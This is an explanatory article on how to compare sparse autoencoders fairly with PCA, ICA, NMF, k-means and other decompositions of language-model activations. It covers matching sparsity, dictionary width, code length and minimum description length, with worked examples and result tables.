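# How to compare sparse autoencoders fairly with simpler decompositions

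## The decompositions and the scores used to compare them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by a vector called the activation, which has 512 numbers in a small research model such as Pythia-70M and several thousand in large models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors carry. The individual coordinates, or neurons, are a poor guide because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A *decomposition* uses a different set of directions, its *dictionary*, and writes each activation as a weighted sum of them.

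Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become the usual tool for decomposing a model's activations. An SAE is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce activations using a few directions at a time from a very large dictionary. Principal component analysis (PCA), k-means clustering and some other statistical methods also produce dictionaries, with far less computation. The methods differ in how many directions their dictionaries contain and how many they use on each token, so the result of a comparison can depend on which of these quantities the experimenter holds equal.

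### A common form

Every method considered here approximates an activation x as

x ≈ Dz + b

where x is a vector of d numbers, D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, z is a vector of m coefficients (the *code*), and b is an offset that stays the same for every token. Each column of D is one direction. A coefficient together with its direction is a *latent*: a hidden unit in an SAE, a component in PCA, a cluster in k-means. The number m is the *dictionary width*, and a dictionary with m greater than d is overcomplete. The *L0* of a code is the number of its non-zero coefficients; papers usually report the average over many tokens. Width counts the latents available, and L0 counts the latents in use.

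An activation x = (4, 6) can be decomposed using an offset b = (1, 1) and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The code z = (0, 0, 5.8) gives the reconstruction (1, 1) + 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.48, 5.64). The error is (−0.48, 0.36), so the squared error is 0.36, and the L0 is 1. The code z = (3, 5, 0) reconstructs x exactly, but its L0 is 2. k-means with a cluster centre at (5, 5) would also have an L0 of 1, but it has no coefficient to adjust, so it would reconstruct x as the centre itself, with a squared error of 2.

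*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) formulates k-means, PCA, non-negative matrix factorization and SAEs as the same problem of choosing D and z to minimise the squared error, under a constraint specific to each method. Independent component analysis (ICA) fits the same form but chooses its directions by a different criterion.

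| Method | Width m | L0 on a token | Negative coefficients? | How to compute the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, ReLU with L1 penalty | Free choice, usually several times d | Varies; the penalty controls the average indirectly | No | Matrix product plus bias, then set negatives to zero |
| SAE, TopK | Free choice, as above | At most k | Normally no | Matrix product plus bias, then keep the k largest |
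| SAE, BatchTopK | Free choice, as above | Varies; averages k in training | Normally no | Keep the largest values across a batch; after training, apply one threshold |
| PCA | At most d | d, or k after truncation | Yes | Subtract the mean, then one matrix product |
| ICA | At most d | Up to d | Yes | Subtract the mean, rescale, rotate |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Free choice | Between k-means and PCA | No | Solve a constrained problem for each activation |
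| k-means | Free choice of cluster number | Exactly 1 | No, the coefficient is 1 | Find the nearest centre |
| Neuron basis | Exactly d | About d, fewer after a ReLU | Yes, except after a ReLU | None: z is x itself |

### Three kinds of sparse autoencoder

The encoder of an SAE multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function to get z. The decoder computes Dz + b. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They trained the network to minimise the squared error plus α‖z‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and α is the penalty's weight. The L1 norm stands in for L0 because the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain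 in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The penalty also reduces the coefficients that stay nonzero, which is called shrinkage. In the example above, if only the direction (0.6, 0.8) is active, the coefficient that minimises squared error plus penalty is 5.8 − α/2. With α = 1 it drops to 5.3, and the squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.61 even though the direction is the same. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) noted in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* that there is no direct analytic link between α and the L0, so reaching an average L0 of, say, 50 means training at several values of α and measuring the L0 that each one gives.

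TopK removes this difficulty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the method, which keeps the k largest hidden units for each input and sets the rest to zero. Once the units are chosen, the remaining computation is linear, and no penalty shrinks the coefficients. BatchTopK instead keeps the Bk largest values across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

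SAEs can behave like the simpler methods they are compared with. When Makhzani and Frey allowed very few hidden units to be active, they saw the network begin training by assigning single hidden units to groups of inputs, much as k-means does. *SplInterp* (2025) reports an experiment on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, in which TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal component added inside each cluster. This toy experiment doesn't show how SAEs would compare with these methods on a language model's activations.

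Older dictionary-learning methods, such as K-SVD, search for a good sparse code for each activation, while an SAE's encoder predicts the code in one pass. This speed makes SAEs practical for the huge number of activations in a language model, but Barez and colleagues note that the predicted code may be worse than the best sparse code. Some of an SAE's error can therefore come from its encoder, even when its dictionary is good.

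### The simpler methods

PCA subtracts the mean activation and finds perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variance. No other fixed set of k directions gives a lower squared error than the top k on the data used for the fit (the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem). The theorem doesn't cover methods that choose different directions for different tokens, as an SAE does. So there are two ways to limit PCA to k latents. *Fixed PCA* keeps the same top k components for every token, and *per-token PCA* keeps the k components whose coefficients are largest in absolute value on that token.

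ICA also starts by subtracting the mean. It then *whitens* the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and looks for the rotation that makes the coefficients as far from Gaussian as possible. The intuition, from *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), is that a direction that responds selectively to certain tokens should look less Gaussian than a random one. The resulting coefficients are mostly non-zero and can be positive or negative, so a component may have two meanings to inspect, one for each sign.

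NMF allows only non-negative numbers in both the dictionary and the code, so parts can add up but never cancel. Plain NMF also needs non-negative data, and many language-model activations contain negative numbers. Researchers therefore tend to use semi-NMF, which keeps the code non-negative but lets the dictionary contain negative numbers. No single matrix turns a new activation into its NMF code. Each code requires solving an equation, as *ConSim* (2025) explains. The neuron basis needs no fitting, since D is the identity matrix and b is zero.

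Fel and colleagues measured how three of these methods trade accuracy against sparsity on the penultimate layers of image classifiers. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. K-means was the sparsest, with 95% of its coefficients equal to zero, compared with 44% for NMF and none for PCA.

### Basic scores

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. If the squared error averages 0.36 and the activations lie at an average squared distance of 12 from their mean, FVU is 0.03 and the decomposition explains 97% of the variance. (Papers compute these averages in more than one way, and the results can differ.)

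*Patched loss* measures how badly the language model predicts the next token after the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and runs the remaining layers. If the model's loss is 3.0 when intact and 3.2 after the replacement, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.2. *Loss recovered* expresses the same result on a scale from the loss of a damaged model to that of the intact one.

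An *autointerp score* rates one latent at a time. A language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activity as the score. Other versions count how often the model correctly picks out the passages that activate the latent.

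### Why a cheaper baseline matters

Training SAEs at scale takes a lot of compute and storage. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For their ICA fits, Liu and Han used one million activations per layer.

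Good reconstruction and readable latents count in an SAE's favour only to the extent that a simpler method fails to match them. Some language models produce massive activations, values far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. At that level, an SAE that explains 99% of the variance does worse than PCA with a single component. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, cite evidence that even random dictionaries may reach automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs.

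Early work on language models included such baselines. Cunningham and colleagues compared the autointerp scores of SAE latents with those of the neuron basis, random directions, PCA and ICA. The SAE latents scored higher on average, though with little advantage in the last layer. Random directions served as a floor, since any direction will be active on some text that a language model can try to describe. The researchers did not treat all the baselines alike. They fitted PCA to as much data as the SAEs, but fitted ICA, which converged slowly, to about 4 million activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For random directions and the residual stream's neuron basis, they set negative coefficients to zero.

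Liu and Han argue that ICA's weak reputation is partly due to software. The 2023 baseline used an unoptimised routine from the scikit-learn library, and such routines often fail to converge on language-model activations. Liu and Han ran their own implementation on a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and only 2 layers passed a strict convergence test. Rescaling each activation to length 1 raised the number to 8, and a looser test that allows 5% of components to converge slowly raised it to 10. The 2023 result is therefore weaker evidence against ICA as a method than against that particular fit, though these runs do not show what a better ICA would have scored in that experiment.

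### Four claims a comparison may test

A researcher who reports that an SAE beats PCA may be making any of four claims, and each calls for its own experiment.

The SAE may give a more *compact description*, meaning it reaches the same squared error with fewer active latents. The usual evidence is a sparsity-fidelity curve, which plots reconstruction quality against L0. The comparison must also account for dictionary width. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an SAE of infinite width could in theory reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 and give no insight into the model. k-means with one cluster per data point would do the same on its training data.

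*Faithfulness to the model's computation* needs its own test, because squared error weights all directions equally and later layers do not. A direction with little variance may have a large effect on the output. Patched loss, compared at equal L0 or equal FVU, tests the whole reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues also tested faithfulness latent by latent, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. They ran a second version of each sentence with a different name, copied the coefficients of selected latents from that run into the original, and counted how many they had to copy before the model's output approached that of the second version. Comparisons of this kind should match the number of latents edited and the size of the edit, since the L0 of the full code limits neither.

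*Readability* is how well a person or a language model can say when a latent is active. It has to be tested separately from reconstruction because, as Rocchi and colleagues point out, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. PCA on a 512-number activation has at most 512 latents and an SAE may have tens of thousands, so an average over 150 latents from each, the number Cunningham and colleagues used, doesn't show how much of the activation the readable latents account for. The experimenter has to decide whether to score a signed component once or to score its positive and negative sides separately.

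*Usefulness on a task* covers detecting a concept, removing it, or steering the model's output. A fair comparison here limits what the user may use, such as the number of latents or labelled examples. Where labels exist, the relevant alternatives include supervised methods that learn a direction for the concept directly from the examples. The evidence on PCA varies with the task. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which it did worse than most baselines, including SAEs, at both steering and concept detection, and other work in which it could outperform SAEs at finding where a model holds particular information.

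Even among SAEs, doing well on one of these claims does not imply doing well on another. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse than its competitors on the standard reconstruction and sparsity measures. But it did substantially better at keeping independent concepts in separate latents, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

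## Holding sparsity equal

Researchers usually compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs at equal L0. PCA and k-means don't fit this procedure directly, because PCA uses nearly every component on every token and k-means uses exactly one cluster per token. The experimenter has to decide how to limit the number of components PCA uses, and in some language models this decision alone changes PCA's error by more than a third.

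### Giving PCA and k-means an L0

Karvonen and colleagues include a PCA baseline in the SAEBench charts. They fitted PCA to 200 million activations, treated every component as a latent and used the mean activation as the offset. Because they dropped no components, the reconstruction is perfect and the L0 is about equal to the length of the activation vector, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Their own SAEs for that model have L0s between about 20 and 1,000, and SAEBench gives 20 to 200 as the range that researchers typically use. PCA's L0 is far above that range. The result also isn't specific to PCA, since the neuron basis, or any random rotation of it, would reconstruct perfectly at the same L0. The baseline is more useful for the benchmark's other tests, such as whether single latents correspond to labelled concepts.

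To match an SAE's sparsity, the experimenter has to drop PCA components. Fixed PCA keeps the same top k components for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applies this method to CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and gives the PCA baseline 16 components because the SAE has 16 active latents per image. This constraint is much tighter for PCA, because all images share the same 16 directions, while the SAE can use a different 16 for each image.

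Per-token PCA removes this difference. Principal components are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. Suppose a token's coefficients on four components are 5, 1, 4 and 0.5, and k is 2. Fixed PCA keeps 5 and 1, and its squared error is 4² + 0.5² = 16.25. Per-token PCA keeps 5 and 4, and its squared error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Keeping the k largest coefficients gives each token the lowest error possible with k components, so per-token PCA never has a higher error than fixed PCA. It also needs no extra training, because the only added step is sorting each token's coefficients.

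k-means has no setting that raises its L0 above 1. The closest SAE is a TopK SAE with k = 1, which can still adjust the size of its one coefficient. Plotting k-means at L0 = 1 beside SAEs at L0 = 64 shows two different operating points, and a lower error for the SAE there doesn't show that its dictionary is better.

### A comparison at 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan compared fixed PCA, per-token PCA and TopK SAEs on nine language models, using activations from a middle layer. They excluded the first principal component when measuring FVU, because massive activations can put most of the variance on it. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components. Per-token PCA used the 64 components with the largest squared coefficients on each token. The SAEs had k = 64 and a width of four times the activation dimension.

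| Model | SAE width | Fixed PCA | Per-token PCA | TopK SAE | TopK SAE, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
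| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

The SAE has the lowest error in every model, but letting PCA choose its components per token closes 45% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE in GPT-2. This share ranges from 23% in Pythia-6.9B to 57% in Pythia-70M. An experimenter who compares an SAE only with fixed PCA would credit this part of the gap to the learned dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two sets of vectors that describe satellite pixels. At k = 16, choosing components per pixel closed 67% of the gap in one set and 50% in the other.

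The design slightly favours PCA. Both PCA baselines spend all 64 coefficients outside the first component, while the ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the first component from the same budget. This matters little in GPT-2, where about 3 of the 64 active latents on an ordinary token point noticeably along the first component, but in Qwen-2.5-7B about 27 do. The last column of the table is the closer match for PCA, because Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training those SAEs and added it back afterwards, which left all 64 latents for the other directions.

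Another weakness is that they evaluated all methods on activations from the training set and used one SAE per model. Neither choice could explain a gap of this size. On held-out text, the average FVU of the GPT-2 SAEs was still 0.141, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 between training runs, and Qwen's FVU rose from 0.316 to 0.330.

The SAEs are also fairly narrow. Delisle and Tan used 9,216 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 65,000. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, doubling the width lowered the FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and halving it raised the FVU to 0.176. The same runs give a rough idea of how many fewer active latents the SAE needs. With k = 32, its FVU was 0.183, about half that of per-token PCA with 64 components, although the evaluation texts differed.

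The same k is also a different restriction in different models. Sixty-four components are an eighth of the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M, but only a sixty-fourth in Pythia-6.9B. Within the Pythia family, fixed PCA's error rises steadily with model size and the SAE's error also rises, so results at k = 64 in a small model shouldn't be read as an estimate for a large one.

### Why equal L0 is not equal information

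An SAE with 64 active latents gives 64 values and also shows which 64 latents, out of perhaps tens of thousands, are active. Fixed PCA doesn't provide this second kind of information because it uses the same components for every input.

One way to count this extra information is to imagine sending the code to someone who already has the dictionary. There are C(m,k) ways to choose k latents from m, where C(m,k) is the binomial coefficient, so naming one choice takes log₂ C(m,k) bits. With four latents and two active, for example, there are six possible pairs, and log₂ 6 is about 2.6 bits. The sender then transmits the k coefficients, each rounded to b bits. The total is

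code length = log₂ C(m,k) + k·b bits per token.

The table applies this to a Gemma-2-2B activation with d = 2,304, an SAE of width 65,536 and b = 8.

| Decomposition | Bits to identify latents | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, k = 64 | 728 | 512 | 1,240 |
| Per-token PCA, k = 64 | 418 | 512 | 930 |
| Fixed PCA, k = 64 | 0 | 512 | 512 |
| Per-token PCA, k = 88 | 534 | 704 | 1,238 |
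| Fixed PCA, k = 155 | 0 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| k-means, 65,536 clusters | 16 | 0 | 16 |

At equal L0, the SAE's code is more than twice as long as fixed PCA's. With the same number of bits as the SAE, fixed PCA could keep 155 components and per-token PCA could keep 88. These numbers depend on the precision, and fixed PCA could keep 246 components at 4 bits per coefficient or 109 at 16 bits. K-means can't match the SAE's code length with any practical number of clusters, since each additional bit requires twice as many clusters.

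The formula can also be used to check Delisle and Tan's results. Their GPT-2 SAE has 3,072 latents, so its code takes about 956 bits, enough for 119 fixed components at 8 bits each. They didn't report PCA's error with 119 components, but a lower bound can be calculated. The 64 components they kept explained 45.5% of the variance outside the first component, an average of 0.71% each. PCA orders its components by variance, so the next 55 can explain at most 0.71% each, or 39.1% in total. PCA's FVU would therefore be at least 0.153, compared with 0.141 for the SAE. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.310 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.449 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.338 for Llama-3.1-8B, all above the SAE's error. For the other five models, the bound is too loose to show which method has the lower error.

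This calculation depends on the assumption of 8 bits per coefficient. PCA's later components have less variance and need fewer bits for the same absolute precision, so an efficient code would fit more than 119 components into the same number of bits. The SAE's code could also be shorter, because log₂ C(m,k) treats all combinations of latents as equally likely, when some latents are active far more often than others. A more careful comparison would measure how often each latent takes each value.

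Code length can also be used to compare sparse methods with each other. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies it to block-sparse codes, which switch on whole groups of directions together. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of four directions, with eight groups active. Specifying the active groups takes about 64 bits, while specifying the active directions of an SAE that could choose any 32 of the 4,000 would take about 265. Both codes have an L0 of 32, so a comparison at equal L0 would ignore the SAE's greater freedom in choosing directions.

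### Minimum description length

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that accounts for the data with the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. In their procedure, the experimenter first sets a tolerance for the error, measured either on the activations or on the language model's loss. The experimenter trains several SAEs that meet the tolerance and rounds their coefficients as coarsely as it allows, then calculates the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits needed to transmit them, and chooses the SAE with the lowest total.

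The same procedure can compare an SAE with PCA. The experimenter gives each method just enough latents to reach the required error, then compares how many bits each one uses. L0 and width then don't have to match, because each active latent takes more bits to encode in a wider dictionary.

To show that a typical SAE does compress activations, Ayonrinde and colleagues used a simpler upper limit of L0 × (B + log₂ m), where B is the number of bits per coefficient. With B = 7, a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token. (The binomial formula gives about 1,100 because it leaves out the order of the active latents, which doesn't matter.) Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. This comparison favors the SAE because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the full activation loses nothing apart from rounding.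 But it also understates the size of the full activation, because 7 bits don't include a sign. The SAE's coefficients are always positive, but the activation's numbers are not, so they should take 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total.

They also considered the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and gave its code length as 13,993 bits. Their formula, 128 × log₂ 50,257 + 7, actually gives about 2,006 bits. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them gives the published 13,993. The SAE's code is still shorter, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 10, and the SAE loses some accuracy.

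Ayonrinde and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives better support for MDL. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and L0s, all with nearly the same reconstruction error. Choosing the lowest L0 would have selected the widest and sparsest SAE, whose latents looked like whole digits memorised from the training set. The narrowest and densest SAE learned small fragments, or patterns resembling principal components. The shortest code came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

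MDL can also be used to rule out a reduction in L0 that adds nothing useful. Suppose features A and B each occur on 20% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.4. An SAE with separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" has an average L0 of 0.36 and the same error, so it looks better on a sparsity-fidelity curve. But its code is longer, at 1.51 bits per token compared with 1.44. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the extra latent would shorten the code, and the second SAE would score better on MDL.

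Papers differ on whether to count the dictionary in the code length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves it out, on the grounds that sender and receiver share it. *Structuring Sparsity* includes it and spreads its bits over the tokens. For the 65,536-latent SAE above, the dictionary contains 151 million numbers. Storing them at 8 bits each adds 2.4 bits per token over 500 million tokens, but about 1,200 bits per token over one million, which nearly doubles the code length. The choice matters most for a wide SAE trained on a small dataset.

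The main objection to MDL is that a short code need not be readable. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this and add a separate requirement called *independent additivity*. A person should be able to understand each latent alone, and understanding all the active latents should amount to understanding their sum. Code length doesn't measure this. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* treats polysemanticity, the tendency of one latent to respond to several unrelated things, as a third quantity alongside code length and error.

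Reconstructions with equal error can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, added a term to the training loss that penalises an SAE for losing information that a linear predictor could extract from the activations. On GPT-2, this reduced the amount of such information lost by about 11% at matched reconstruction error. A pair of SAEs for Pythia showed no improvement when the predictors could use only a few latents, so the gain may not help someone who inspects latents one at a time.

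### Averages and signs

A reported L0 of 64 can mean that exactly 64 latents are active on every token, or that the number averages 64 but varies widely between tokens. TopK SAEs and the two limited forms of PCA have a nearly constant L0 across tokens. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs can use more latents on tokens that are harder to reconstruct.

PCA can also use a different number of components on each token, as a BatchTopK SAE does with latents, if the experimenter pools the squared coefficients from a whole batch and keeps the largest. Suppose two tokens have squared coefficients (9, 8, 7, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 0). Keeping two per token leaves a total squared error of 9. Keeping the four largest overall gives three to the first token and one to the second, which reduces the error to 3 with the same average L0 of 2. This is the appropriate PCA baseline for a BatchTopK SAE, though tokens with massive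 activations may take up much of the budget. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares a BatchTopK SAE with PCA limited to k components on every pixel, so some of the gap that remained there may come from the SAE's flexible budget rather than its dictionary.

An SAE's actual L0 may also differ from the researcher's target. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, ReLU SAEs meant to be comparable with k = 64 had L0s of about 49 in GPT-2 and 74 in Gemma-2-2B. Their original code also overstated some average L0s by 6.5%, because it counted activity on 106,496 tokens but divided by 100,000, an error they corrected. Measuring L0 on the same evaluation tokens used to measure the error is safer than relying on the training setting.

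Most SAE latents can only be positive, so an SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to cover what one principal component covers. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found such pairs in Gemma Scope. When comparing widths, one signed latent is therefore equivalent to about two unsigned ones. This is consistent with the bit count, since halving the dictionary saves about one bit per active latent and recording the sign takes one bit. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes* (2026) reports simulations with random dictionaries and Gaussian data in which signed coefficients allowed a dictionary half the size with almost no loss.

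In the Gemma-2-2B example, the sign makes only a small difference. If PCA's 8 bits include a sign and the SAE needs only 7 bits, the SAE's code shrinks from 1,240 to 1,176 bits, and fixed PCA can keep 147 components instead of 155.

### Choosing the L0

A comparison at one L0 can give a result that doesn't hold at another. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0s between 20 and 200, and training baselines in the same way, because many of their scores correlate strongly with L0. Otherwise a method may appear better only because its SAEs were denser or sparser. In their results for Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed best at L0s below 100, and the other designs were clearly separated. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences became very small. The Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures at L0s of about 40 to 200, but often lost that lead above 200.

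Other properties can get worse as reconstruction improves. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that R², the share of variance explained, rose from 0.89 to 0.94 in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 Small as L0 increased from 32 to 128. Over the same range, a measure of agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds fell from 0.83 to 0.71. In a toy model with 32 known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that raising k from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about 34 but lowered the SAE's precision in recovering the true features from 1.00 to 0.11.

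*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that too low an L0 causes a different problem, because it rewards an SAE for learning the wrong directions. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that they appear together on half of all tokens and alone on a quarter each. If only one latent can be active, a dictionary of the true directions has no error on tokens with one feature and a squared error of 1 on tokens with both, an average of 0.5. A dictionary of the mixed directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) has an error of 0.36 on tokens with one feature but only 0.04 on tokens with both, an average of 0.2. Minimising squared error therefore favours the mixed dictionary. If two latents could be active, the true directions would reconstruct every token exactly. The mixed directions would still have an error of 0.36 on tokens with one feature, because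 the SAE can't use a negative coefficient to cancel the unwanted part.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect with artificial activations built from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed them and had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A sparsity-fidelity curve would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one. They also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it when training starts there.

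SAEs with too high an L0 also mixed features, but many of their latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. The damage from a low L0 was hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, the SAE still ended with many incorrect latents. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 avoided this problem. The direction of the change therefore matters when researchers save compute by training one SAE and adjusting its L0 to produce a sparsity-fidelity curve.

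There is no list of true features for real language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions as an indirect sign of mixing. Mixed latents share components and therefore point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have L0s below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

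The figure of 200 is much less certain than the result in the artificial data. In one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0s, so it could rule out very low values but not identify the best one. At an L0 of 750, the SAE showed signs of being too dense for some latents and too sparse for others, which suggests there may be no single correct L0. The artificial features were also perpendicular and added linearly, and neither may be true of a language model's features.

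Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that MDL can't be used to choose the L0 for a dictionary of fixed width. MDL compares SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing the L0 at a fixed width changes the error. Finding the L0 with the most readable latents requires other evidence, such as the similarity measure or tests on labelled concepts.

PCA has no equivalent problem, because its directions stay the same whatever k is. An SAE's directions depend on the L0 used in training, so each point on its curve comes from a different dictionary. The Gemma-2-2B SAE that beat per-token PCA at 64 coefficients had an L0 well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for that model. Its lower error shows that it describes activations more compactly than PCA at that setting, but part of the advantage may come from mixing correlated features, which would make its latents harder to interpret.

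## Holding dictionary width, parameters and compute equal

Two decompositions with the same L0 can differ greatly in size. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B may have 65,536 latents, while PCA on the same activations has at most 2,304 components, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. The experimenter can narrow the SAE, replace PCA with a method that allows any width, or match parameters or compute instead of width. Each choice favours a different method.

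### Matching the width

Narrowing the SAE to d latents puts it at a disadvantage, since people usually train one to get more directions than dimensions. The test is still informative, because a narrow SAE can learn directions that aren't perpendicular. A width of 2d is arguably the closer match, since it takes about two non-negative latents to represent one signed component. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, an SAE of width 2d had less than half the FVU of per-token PCA at the same k, though on different evaluation texts. Most of the SAE's advantage in GPT-2 therefore doesn't depend on a very wide dictionary.

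k-means can have as many clusters as the SAE has latents. Matching it this way favours the SAE on reconstruction, because k-means must describe each activation by a single centre. The match is more even on tasks that use one latent at a time, such as detecting a concept.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a relative of k-means on such a task. The method subtracts the mean from each activation, rescales the result to length 1 and compares it with a list of stored activations. If the nearest one lies within a chosen distance, the new activation joins its cluster; otherwise it becomes the centre of a new one. The chosen distance determines the number of clusters, so the experimenter can't set the dictionary width directly.

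The AxBench benchmark has 500 named concepts and scores methods by AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't. The clustering method scored 0.881 with 5,796 clusters. Two entries based on Gemma Scope SAEs scored 0.755 and 0.911. The lower-scoring entry uses one latent assigned to each concept in advance, while the higher-scoring one uses labelled examples to search about 16,000 latents. The clustering method also used labels to choose a cluster, so the higher-scoring entry is the fairer comparison, though its wider dictionary gave it more candidates. The training text also differed, since the clusters came from a public dataset, the Pile, and the SAEs from text resembling Gemma's own training data.

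An SAE's nominal width can also overstate its real width, because some latents never activate on any input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found few patterns as to which training runs produced many of these dead latents (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). At one group of sites in Pythia-2.8B, they cut the width to a quarter of the usual width because so many latents died in early runs. A width comparison should therefore count only the latents that activate at least occasionally on the evaluation text.

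### Counting parameters and operations

The costs below are for activations of d = 2,304 numbers, a dictionary of m = 65,536 latents and k = 64 active latents. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, each with dm weights, plus m encoder biases and d decoder biases. k-means stores m centres, and full PCA stores d directions and the mean:

- SAE: 2dm + m + d ≈ 302 million parameters
- k-means: dm ≈ 151 million
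- PCA: d² + d ≈ 5.3 million

The SAE formula also shows how an SAE can have more parameters than the model it describes. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion parameters, but the formula gives 4.8 billion for an SAE with about a million latents. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) reports a similar figure, "almost 5 billion", for the largest SAEs for that model.

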